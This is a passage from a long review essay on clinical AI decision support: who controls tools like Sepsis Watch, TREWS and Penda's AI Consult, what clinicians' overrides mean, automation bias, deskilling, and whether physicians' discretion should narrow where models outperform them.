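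On this view, a hospital could sincerely consult nurses about the design of a screen and still give them no say over whether to buy the tool, how many nurses to employ or who benefits from any time it saves. Duke's nurses did change how Sepsis Watch worked, but the hospital's leaders decided whether to keep it. Although the nurses' work was indispensable, it gave them little bargaining power, because a nurse who stops making the calls may harm a patient and will probably get into trouble. Nurses have more influence if they can object together, through a union or a professional body.

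Some nurses already object to AI in hospitals. In a 2024 union survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 60% of nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Among those whose employers used automated systems to predict patients' outcomes and needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. These figures may overstate discontent among nurses in general, because the union that ran the survey campaigns on the issue. Hundreds of union nurses also demonstrated outside Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, in San Francisco (404 Media, *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals*). A president of National Nurses United told Tech Policy Press, in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, that the union's opposition grew out of earlier fights over algorithms that were supposed to relieve nursing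 shortages.

Others accept AI but want to change who is in charge of it. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Hospital as a Site of Struggle* proposes legislation to put nurses in charge of implementing it. According to HIT Consultant, the American Nurses Association wants nurses to be the final authority in care decisions and considers opaque systems incompatible with professional accountability. Taken strictly, the objection to opaque systems would rule out a score like Duke's.

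Hospitals and their advisers reply that AI can give nurses back time and authority. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* cites Mercy Health, where a generative AI care plan cut the time nurses spent on end-of-shift notes by 83%. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* describes a warning system that uses patterns in nurses' charting as a sign that a patient is deteriorating, so their concern counts even if nobody has acted on it. These benefits are real, but McKinsey sells advice on such projects, and the 83% figure doesn't show whether nurses spent the saved time with patients or were given more patients.

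The examples also differ in who does the extra work. A tool that shortens nurses' paperwork benefits the people who use it, so they need little persuasion. Sepsis Watch gave nurses more to do to meet a goal that mattered most to hospital leaders. *AI on the Front Lines* (Kellogg, Sendak and Balu, 2022) describes another Duke tool with the same problem. Leaders of the intensive care unit wanted to prevent overcrowding, and the tool was meant to help emergency clinicians send certain heart attack patients elsewhere. The unit would gain free beds, while the emergency clinicians would have to make the decision and answer for it if a patient deteriorated. Consulting those clinicians might have improved the tool's design without giving them any more reason to use it.

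### Who speaks for patients?

Patients usually have the least say in a clinical AI tool, even though they have the most at stake. Duke's developers recognised patients as stakeholders but relied on others to represent them. An ethics board reviewed the project, and the tool supplemented ordinary care, in which patients could deal with their own clinicians. The developers accepted that tools that interact more directly with patients would need more than this.

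An ethics board is meant to protect people from unacceptable risks in research, not to find out which problem patients would like a hospital to solve or how many false alarms they would tolerate. Clinicians know more about this and want their patients to recover, but their interests are not identical to their patients'. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a physician's time on the telephone, while the patient may have extra blood tests, unnecessary antibiotics and a longer stay.

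Clinicians can still represent patients' interests well, as the Thai nurses did when they raised the cost of an unnecessary referral. But a nurse who steered a poor patient away from screening because of that cost would be making the patient's decision for them. The decision might also be wrong, since some people would willingly lose a day's pay to find out whether they were going blind.

Researchers have mostly used the same proxies. The 2026 scoping review found few patient perspectives in its 13 studies and partly attributes this to their focus on tools for clinicians. In one study of a depression tool from the 2023 review, it was clinicians who reported that the tool had increased patients' understanding of their treatment and trust in it.

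Patients could usefully advise on the alert threshold, because they bear the consequences of both missed cases and unneeded treatment. A sepsis survivor might accept many false alarms, while someone who spent two nights in hospital on antibiotics for an infection they didn't have might accept fewer. At Duke, the nurses' workload largely determined the threshold.

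## What do clinicians do with a model's output when the decision stays theirs?

Professional discretion is a clinician's authority to weigh, follow or reject a model's output when deciding about a patient. At Duke, for example, nurses could call the physician about any patient the model flagged, but the physician could always decline to treat.

### Reasons for leaving the decision with clinicians

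Clinicians know things that aren't in the record. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 interview-based studies, eight of them about tools in real use. Clinicians said the tools had no access to free-text notes, bedside observations or patients' insurance information. They also noticed errors in the record, such as a temperature entered as 20 degrees.

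The definition of sepsis is disputed, so a physician may also reject a flag because they disagree with the model's developers about what counts as sepsis, even if they accept the model's calculations.

Clinicians also have to justify what they do. Sendak and colleagues found that staff could work with an unexplained score, but that a decision to treat still needed an explanation. A high score is a poor explanation for a patient who reacts badly to an antibiotic, or for the colleague who takes over the next shift. Staff have to find better reasons in the chart or at the bedside, such as a fever, falling blood pressure or a likely source of infection. In *Between the monitor and the bedside*, Schiavi (2026), a Johns Hopkins physician, adds that patients and families most need a clinician's judgement and responsibility when the outcome is uncertain.

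None of this proves that clinicians decide better than a model would. Extra information helps only if they weigh it well, and discretion can also let them keep bad habits. Parsons and colleagues found that some clinicians were so sure of their own judgement that they disregarded the output completely.

### Interviews with users of two sepsis systems

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports interviews that Duke researchers held with seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses in early 2019, a few months after Sepsis Watch went live. Four of the 15 had helped design the system.

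The nurses generally thought the model was accurate, but the physicians were less convinced. One physician complained that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, repeating a suspicion the physician already had. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Several physicians said they would trust the model more if someone told them about cases it had caught and they had missed. The team had given the nurses data on the programme's success, which may partly explain why the nurses trusted the model more.

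Nurses also reported that some physicians feared a malpractice suit if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. Physicians still had the formal authority to decide, but a call from a nurse could make it feel riskier not to treat.

Physicians reported that flags they distrusted still led them to watch those patients more closely or order tests sooner. One described waiting for the phone to ring and imagining the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs "looking down on me", and thought this vigilance was partly a good thing.

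The other system is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which alerts clinicians inside the health record. They can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until they know more. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital.

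None of the clinicians fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly believed that the system checked measurements against fixed limits. They used it anyway, and came to trust it by seeing how it behaved with different kinds of patient. Endorsements from colleagues and department heads helped, as did descriptions of how the developers had tested it. Clinicians also valued being able to question the designers, have the alert's sensitivity adjusted to their patients and follow their own judgement when they disagreed with it. The screen marked the most influential measurements with a star, but clinicians had little time to explore such features.

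Physicians at both hospitals were reluctant to act on a warning before they could see signs of illness. A Duke nurse said that emergency physicians would not treat patients with stable vital signs, even though the purpose was to act before those signs worsened. The TREWS developers responded to similar feedback by holding back each alert until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction. The delay gave physicians something to verify and probably made the alerts easier to accept, but it also meant less early warning. If physicians must be able to justify each treatment, a model's warning can't be useful long before they can see evidence of illness.

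Both studies are small, and each covers one hospital. Henry and the senior researcher, Suchi Saria, had helped to develop TREWS. The hospital's previous sepsis alert was also so irritating that almost any replacement might have pleased its users. Interviews, moreover, show only what people think they do. Several TREWS users worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, but few people would report doing this in their own work.

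### Measured responses to deployed tools

Usage data from TREWS fit the favourable interviews. Over two years at five hospitals, it produced 31,591 alerts. According to Henry and colleagues, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. Most other systems either have reported response rates of 6% to 45% or need dedicated staff. But clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 34% of all alerts. It would therefore be correct to report either that they ignored 11% of alerts or that they left 66% unconfirmed.

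*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review of 50 studies, found only four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. Override rates can exceed 90% for older kinds of medication alert, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026).

The best recent data on a language-model assistant come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and a one-year internship. In the first version of Penda's assistant, AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button to get comments on the current visit. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from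 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the system. In response to its output, clinicians made no changes to their notes in 62% of visits, minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%. Many of the unchanged notes may have needed no important change, since the reviewers had no safety concern about the clinician's original notes in 63% of all visits. In 115 visits the advice itself was potentially harmful. Clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of these and did not act on it in the other 48, which a simple count of overrides would include as failures to use the tool.

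Penda then rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically whenever a clinician finishes an entry, such as a diagnosis. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. They can still leave the entry unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Penda had split them at random within each clinic. The software also ran its checks for the second group but did not show them the results.

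Response was measured mainly by the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of at least one part of the visit was still red. At first this was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. After Penda made the software faster and local champions coached their colleagues, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

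Korom and colleagues point out that a high rate could mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them or deliberately decided against them. Penda nonetheless showed each clinician their own rate and how it compared with their peers'. This probably helped lower the rate, but it also put pressure on clinicians who had good reasons to disagree.

Whether that pressure was justified depends on whether the red alerts were right. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment check ended in red, compared with 34% where it ended in green. For the choice of tests, the figures were 29% and 31%, so a red alert did not help predict whether the reviewers would find an error. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Fewer red alerts also do not necessarily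 mean healthier patients. A randomised trial at Penda's clinics found better decisions but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

### What an override can mean

Suppose a sepsis model sends 100 alerts, 20 of them for patients who have sepsis. A careful physician who rejects the 80 false alarms and a tired one who dismisses 80 alerts at random both have an override rate of 80%, but the tired one misses about 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis. A physician who overrode only 20 alerts would treat at least 60 patients for sepsis they did not have. The right override rate therefore depends on the share of the model's alerts that are correct (its positive predictive value, or PPV), and a low rate can be a bad sign.

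*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns against assuming that an override reflects fatigue or unsafe care. The clinician may have received a duplicate message, known of an exception or made a justified decision.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined a prompt to treat high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides (88%), they chose the reasons "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". They were postponing the decision, which is sensible after a single high reading, provided that somebody repeats the measurement.

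*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of these warnings, but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 4% of the warnings for other patients. Many were probably continuing a drug that the patient had seemed to tolerate, which may or may not have been safe. If a hospital ranked its departments by override rate, the ranking could reflect how many patients in each had already taken these painkillers rather than how careful the doctors were.

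Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that fires if a physician starts checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacist has finished, and another that appears by accident when an outpatient doctor opens the record. Clinicians can do little with such alerts except dismiss them, and each one adds to alert fatigue.

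To tell these explanations apart, a hospital has to record why the clinician overrode the alert, when they did so and what happened to the patient afterwards. For a sepsis alert, the patterns might look like this:

| Explanation | Reason given | Timing | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor model | Findings that point to another illness | After opening the chart | Few flagged patients have sepsis, whether or not clinicians accepted the alert |
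| Good judgement | A fact the model lacked | After opening the chart or seeing the patient | Sepsis is rare after overrides and common after accepted alerts |
| Late alert | "Already treating" | After the first antibiotic order | The patient has sepsis and is already receiving care |
| Fatigue | None, or the quickest option to click | Within seconds, often after many other alerts | Sepsis is about as common after overrides as after accepted alerts |

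These patterns show up only across many alerts, because a physician can reject a single alert for good reasons and still turn out to be wrong. The reason given for a rejection is weak evidence by itself, since a busy clinician may pick any option that closes the window. If the clinician promised a test, the hospital should check whether it took place.

A model's output may prompt useful checks even when the clinician is right to override it. Parsons and colleagues found that clinicians who disagreed with an output often consulted a colleague, examined the patient again or ordered a test. They therefore reject the assumption, found in their reading of World Health Organization guidance, that a system adds little when clinicians disregard its results. If the patient recovers after such a check, the log will show only the override.

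### Four ways to present the output

An interrupting alert, such as Penda's red pop-up, puts a message on the clinician's screen but doesn't ensure that they think about it, and each unnecessary alert makes them less patient. In early tests, Penda's model produced too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories. The gaps were real, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking too much to fill them all, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, which clinicians need before they can choose tests or make a diagnosis.

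A passive display leaves clinicians freer but is easier to overlook, as AI Consult's original button was. Obong'o and colleagues recommend alternatives to tools that clinicians must ask for help, because overconfident clinicians won't ask. A tool also needs to show when it has no warning to give. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited after each entry in case a warning was coming.

At Duke, nurses called physicians about the model's output. Physicians said the calls got their attention and tired them less than pop-ups did, though one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Relaying the output through nurses also added delay. According to the interviews, nurses often grouped several patients into one call, and some waited for more data to appear in the chart before calling, which meant they were partly deciding when a patient would get attention. After the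 interviews, Duke stopped requiring calls about patients whom a physician had already started treating or had clearly judged not to have sepsis.

Parsons and colleagues suggest that clinicians form their own judgement before they see the model's output. This reduces the risk that the output will steer their thinking (automation bias), and it leaves a clear record of what the clinician concluded and what the model produced. The rebuilt AI Consult roughly follows this order, since it comments on an entry the clinician has already made. But the comment has to arrive soon after the entry. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but found that by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable about taking it back.

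None of these studies compared the four designs using the same model and staff. The choice of design depends partly on whether the clinician is already thinking about the problem. A clinician diagnosing a cough can commit to an answer before seeing the model's. An early sepsis alert is meant for patients nobody yet suspects of having sepsis, so there is no judgement to commit to, and the hospital has to interrupt somebody.

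## Do clinicians catch the model's mistakes?

Hospitals and regulators often count on people to catch an AI system's errors. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, conclude that clinicians working with AI do better than either clinicians or AI alone. But their article is a narrative review, which did not pool or systematically compare the results of the studies it cites. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, support the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but point out that overseers can miss a system's errors and introduce errors of their own. Badly designed oversight can also make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

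### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Clinicians override it in 80 cases, correcting 50 of its errors but changing 30 right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 80 errors, including the 50 that clinicians missed and the 30 they introduced. The overrides make the tool safer, but they reduce the total by only 20 errors, even though clinicians corrected 50.

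If a model makes *E* errors, and clinicians correct *m* of them but change *s* right answers to wrong ones, *E* − *m* + *s* errors remain. Overrides reduce errors only if *m* is larger than *s*, so for a yes-or-no question, clinicians have to be right in more than half of their overrides.

Clinicians find it harder to improve on a model's answers as the model gets better. The clinicians in the example caught half of the model's errors and rejected one in 30 of its right answers. If the hospital buys a better model that makes only 20 errors, and the clinicians keep the same habits, they will correct 10 errors and replace about 33 right answers with wrong ones. That leaves about 43 errors, more than twice as many as the model would have made alone. With these habits, clinicians reduce the number of errors only if the model is wrong in more than about 6% of cases.

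The calculation treats all errors as equal, but some are more serious than others. Catching ten missed cases of sepsis could easily be worth 33 unnecessary blood tests. It also compares the clinicians with the model alone, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs to know how well its clinicians do without one.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers usually study automation bias by planting errors in the advice given to clinicians. In a 2023 randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and explaining the predictions did not significantly reduce the harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites the study to argue that evaluators should check whether a plausible second opinion pushes physicians towards the wrong decision, as well as whether it is correct.

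*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several other experiments. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. The effect may differ in size in practice, because the readings had no consequences for patients and real products are wrong far less often. However, a tool that is seldom wrong could also make readers less watchful.

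A model can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the same thing could happen with a sepsis alert if staff assume that a patient who isn't flagged is safe.

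These errors may have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert. Telling clinicians to distrust computers might not help much if the problem is how people take advice when they are unsure.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a study of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model. The group that received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the group that received the model's normal suggestions.

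KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about this research, puts the drop in accuracy at 14 percentage points and describes the comparison group as "unassisted", although that group had error-free advice. The drop therefore combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice, and doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI. It also doesn't show that the course was useless, since everyone in the trial had taken it. In a separate trial mentioned in the announcement, training in AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points.

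All of these were test cases. In real care, clinicians at the Kenyan clinics described earlier also adopted most of the potentially harmful advice they received.

### Higher accuracy, with some right answers lost

Studies that plant errors in a model's advice show what bad advice can do, but they exaggerate how often it occurs. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model's real answers, including its mistakes. The 46 physicians, all in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the model's answers with their sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

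That is a large net gain, and a hospital that looked only at physicians before and after would be pleased. But the published counts also allow a comparison with the model alone:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Model wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians did better with the model than without it, but worse than if they had always accepted its answer, which was right 87.5% of the time. They corrected 31 of the model's 92 errors but replaced 67 of its right answers with wrong ones, which raised the number of errors to 128. However, these were exam questions, and the physicians had no patient to examine and no facts that the model lacked.

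*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested physicians in conditions closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with or without an assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time. Physicians who could not see it did so 39% of the time, because some cases are hard for both physicians and software. The 17-point difference could be due to chance in a study this small. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

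People also seem to be poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI improved the diagnoses of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. A hospital that surveys its staff about a tool may therefore learn how often the tool changes their minds but not whether it changes them for the better.

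### When clinicians improve on weak advice

Clinicians can also do far better than the model they use. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that recommends how much fluid to give sepsis patients and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model's choices looked better overall than the treating clinicians'. That advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

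The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians and had five sepsis experts grade every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, but the difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant.

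The advice influenced physicians about as much when it was bad as when it was good. They chose the exact treatment that the model recommended in 27% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose it in 8%. But when the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid or a lower dose, and these adjusted treatments were usually better. One participant wrote that the AI made them think more about the patient because it felt like being watched.

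Other physicians in the experiment saw two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. The researchers had expected these formats to reduce over-reliance by leaving more of the reasoning to the physician. Physicians did no better with either format than with the single recommendation, and those who saw what to avoid did significantly worse. Many of them said they would rather know what to do.

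### Do explanations expose errors?

Clinicians who can see a model's reasoning might notice when it is bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no AI. Neither a diagnosis alone nor a ranked list of five made a significant difference.

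The list was also the most misleading format. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in at least 63% of cases, compared with about 30% or less for the other two formats. Physicians are taught to consider several possible diagnoses, so one might have expected a list to make them more careful.

It is less certain that the reasoning itself caused the improvement. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, so radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another found no significant benefit, but it kept only cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, which left out cases where the format mattered most.

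Explaining AI predictions on medical images has added little to clinicians' accuracy. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

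Chanda and colleagues' results suggest why explanations can backfire. When the model was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A citation that appears to support a wrong answer gives the clinician a reason to stop checking. The sources also helped physicians accept correct advice, so removing them would lose that benefit. An explanation is probably most useful when a clinician can check it against something independent, such as the image or the patient.

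### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rarely work without AI may become worse at catching its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

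A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study was observational, and the patients may have changed between the two periods. If doctors began to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, for example, they would find fewer adenomas in the procedures done without AI even if nobody had lost any skill. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients.

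A later trial did not find a loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
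|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, these doctors neither kept the benefit nor lost skill once the AI was removed.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it for others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. That would offer little reassurance to a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because its doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the software fails. The Norwegian trial also had limitations. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer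 procedures in the last phase, and the trial did not count small polyps, which account for much of the difference AI makes. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, but the doctors may have been gaining experience.

Switching the AI off on randomly chosen days would provide better evidence. Doctors then could not choose which patients they examined without it, and the comparison could continue for years.

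Hospitals have begun to act without waiting for such evidence. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that they were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) describes how Banner Health, a US health system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, who may never acquire skills that older colleagues risk losing. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) covers a survey which found that physicians' use of AI surged in 2026 despite worries about its accuracy and its effect on newer staff.

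Some people doubt that every old skill is worth saving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, they could handle many of those complications without opening it. His example is reassuring about skills that better technology has replaced. Eric Poon of Duke Health asks in the same article which skills clinicians need to retain. A reasonable answer is those they need to notice when the AI is wrong, because a hospital that relies on physicians to check a model depends on those skills.

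### Should discretion narrow where the model is better?

The case for narrowing clinicians' discretion begins with results in which the model alone did better than physicians using it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and if newer ones make fewer errors, clinicians have fewer to correct and more chances to override a right answer. On this view, a physician who overrides a more accurate model exposes the patient to an avoidable risk.

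Hospitals can also reduce human checking without eliminating it. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading work.

Defenders of discretion reply that averages hide cases where only the clinician knows the decisive fact because it isn't in the chart. Experiments with written cases usually give the physician and the model the same information, which removes the clinician's main advantage. Sivaraman and colleagues' results also support caution about averages, since their model looked better than clinicians across all patients but not in the complex cases where clinicians most wanted help.

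Physicians' organisations defend discretion too. In its framework, the American Medical Association insists that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens (2026), *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). When the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the association and five specialty societies objected that portraying AI as smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise (Littrell (2026), *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). These groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, but they may still be right.

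Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on the GPT-4 trial, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But they argue that clinicians must keep the decisions about treatment, because somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result. Measurements of accuracy cannot refute this argument, but it supports less strongly letting a clinician override a diagnosis, which is right or wrong whatever the patient values.

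The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In the earlier example, the model made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and clinicians overrode it 80 times. Suppose that in 32 of those overrides the clinician had relevant information that the model lacked, and that these corrected 30 errors and introduced two. The other 48 overrides, in which the clinician simply disagreed, corrected 20 errors and introduced 28.

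| Rule | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Free overrides | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Overrides only with a fact the model lacked | 30 | 2 | 72 |

Here the best rule limits clinicians' discretion but still protects the cases that defenders of discretion care about. With different numbers, it could be the wrong rule. An experienced physician may sense that something is wrong before being able to say what, and if such hunches were right more often than not, forbidding physicians to act on them would add errors. A busy clinician could also invent a fact to satisfy the rule.

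### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test the defenders' claim with simulated patients. The model would get only the chart, and in some cases a physician could learn a decisive fact only by talking to or examining the patient. Researchers would randomly assign physicians to work alone, to override the model freely, or to override it only if they could name a fact it lacked. They would also score the model alone. If physicians overrode the model mainly when they had the decisive fact, free discretion would look justified. If they overrode it just as often in other cases and were usually wrong, the argument for narrowing their discretion would be much stronger.

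For treatment, researchers need real patients, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the option the clinician rejected. Discretion makes a difference only when the clinician and the model disagree, so a trial could randomise just those cases, giving half the patients the clinician's choice and half the model's. This would be ethical only if both choices were within accepted practice, patients consented and the clinician could withdraw anyone for whom the model's choice seemed dangerous. Those withdrawals would probably include many cases where the clinician knew something important, so the trial would need to report them separately. If clinicians disagreed with the model in 8% of cases, as in the example, researchers would need to screen 12,500 patients to find 1,000 disagreements.

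## Do patients fare better where these tools are in use?

Most evaluations of clinical AI don't measure what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covers 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, only three of which reported clinical outcomes. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems*, a 2026 review of warning systems for deteriorating patients, counts 70 reported outcomes, and only six were reductions in mortality.

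Studies that count deaths vary in the strength of their evidence. The weakest compare patients whose clinicians responded differently to the same alert, while the strongest randomly assign which clinicians get the tool.

### Quick and slow responses to TREWS

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals whom the TREWS alert had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

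Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it can't show how they would have fared without TREWS. Clinicians also decided which alerts to confirm quickly. When a patient has a high fever and obvious pneumonia, the alert is easy to confirm and the patient is easy to treat. A patient with vague symptoms may wait for hours, and would have been in more danger with or without an alert.

Staffing could have a similar effect. Suppose TREWS does nothing for patients, but clinicians on well-staffed shifts both answer alerts faster and give better care:

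| | Confirmed within three hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on well-staffed shifts (10% die) | 800 | 200 |
| Patients on short-staffed shifts (16% die) | 400 | 600 |
| Deaths | 144 | 116 |
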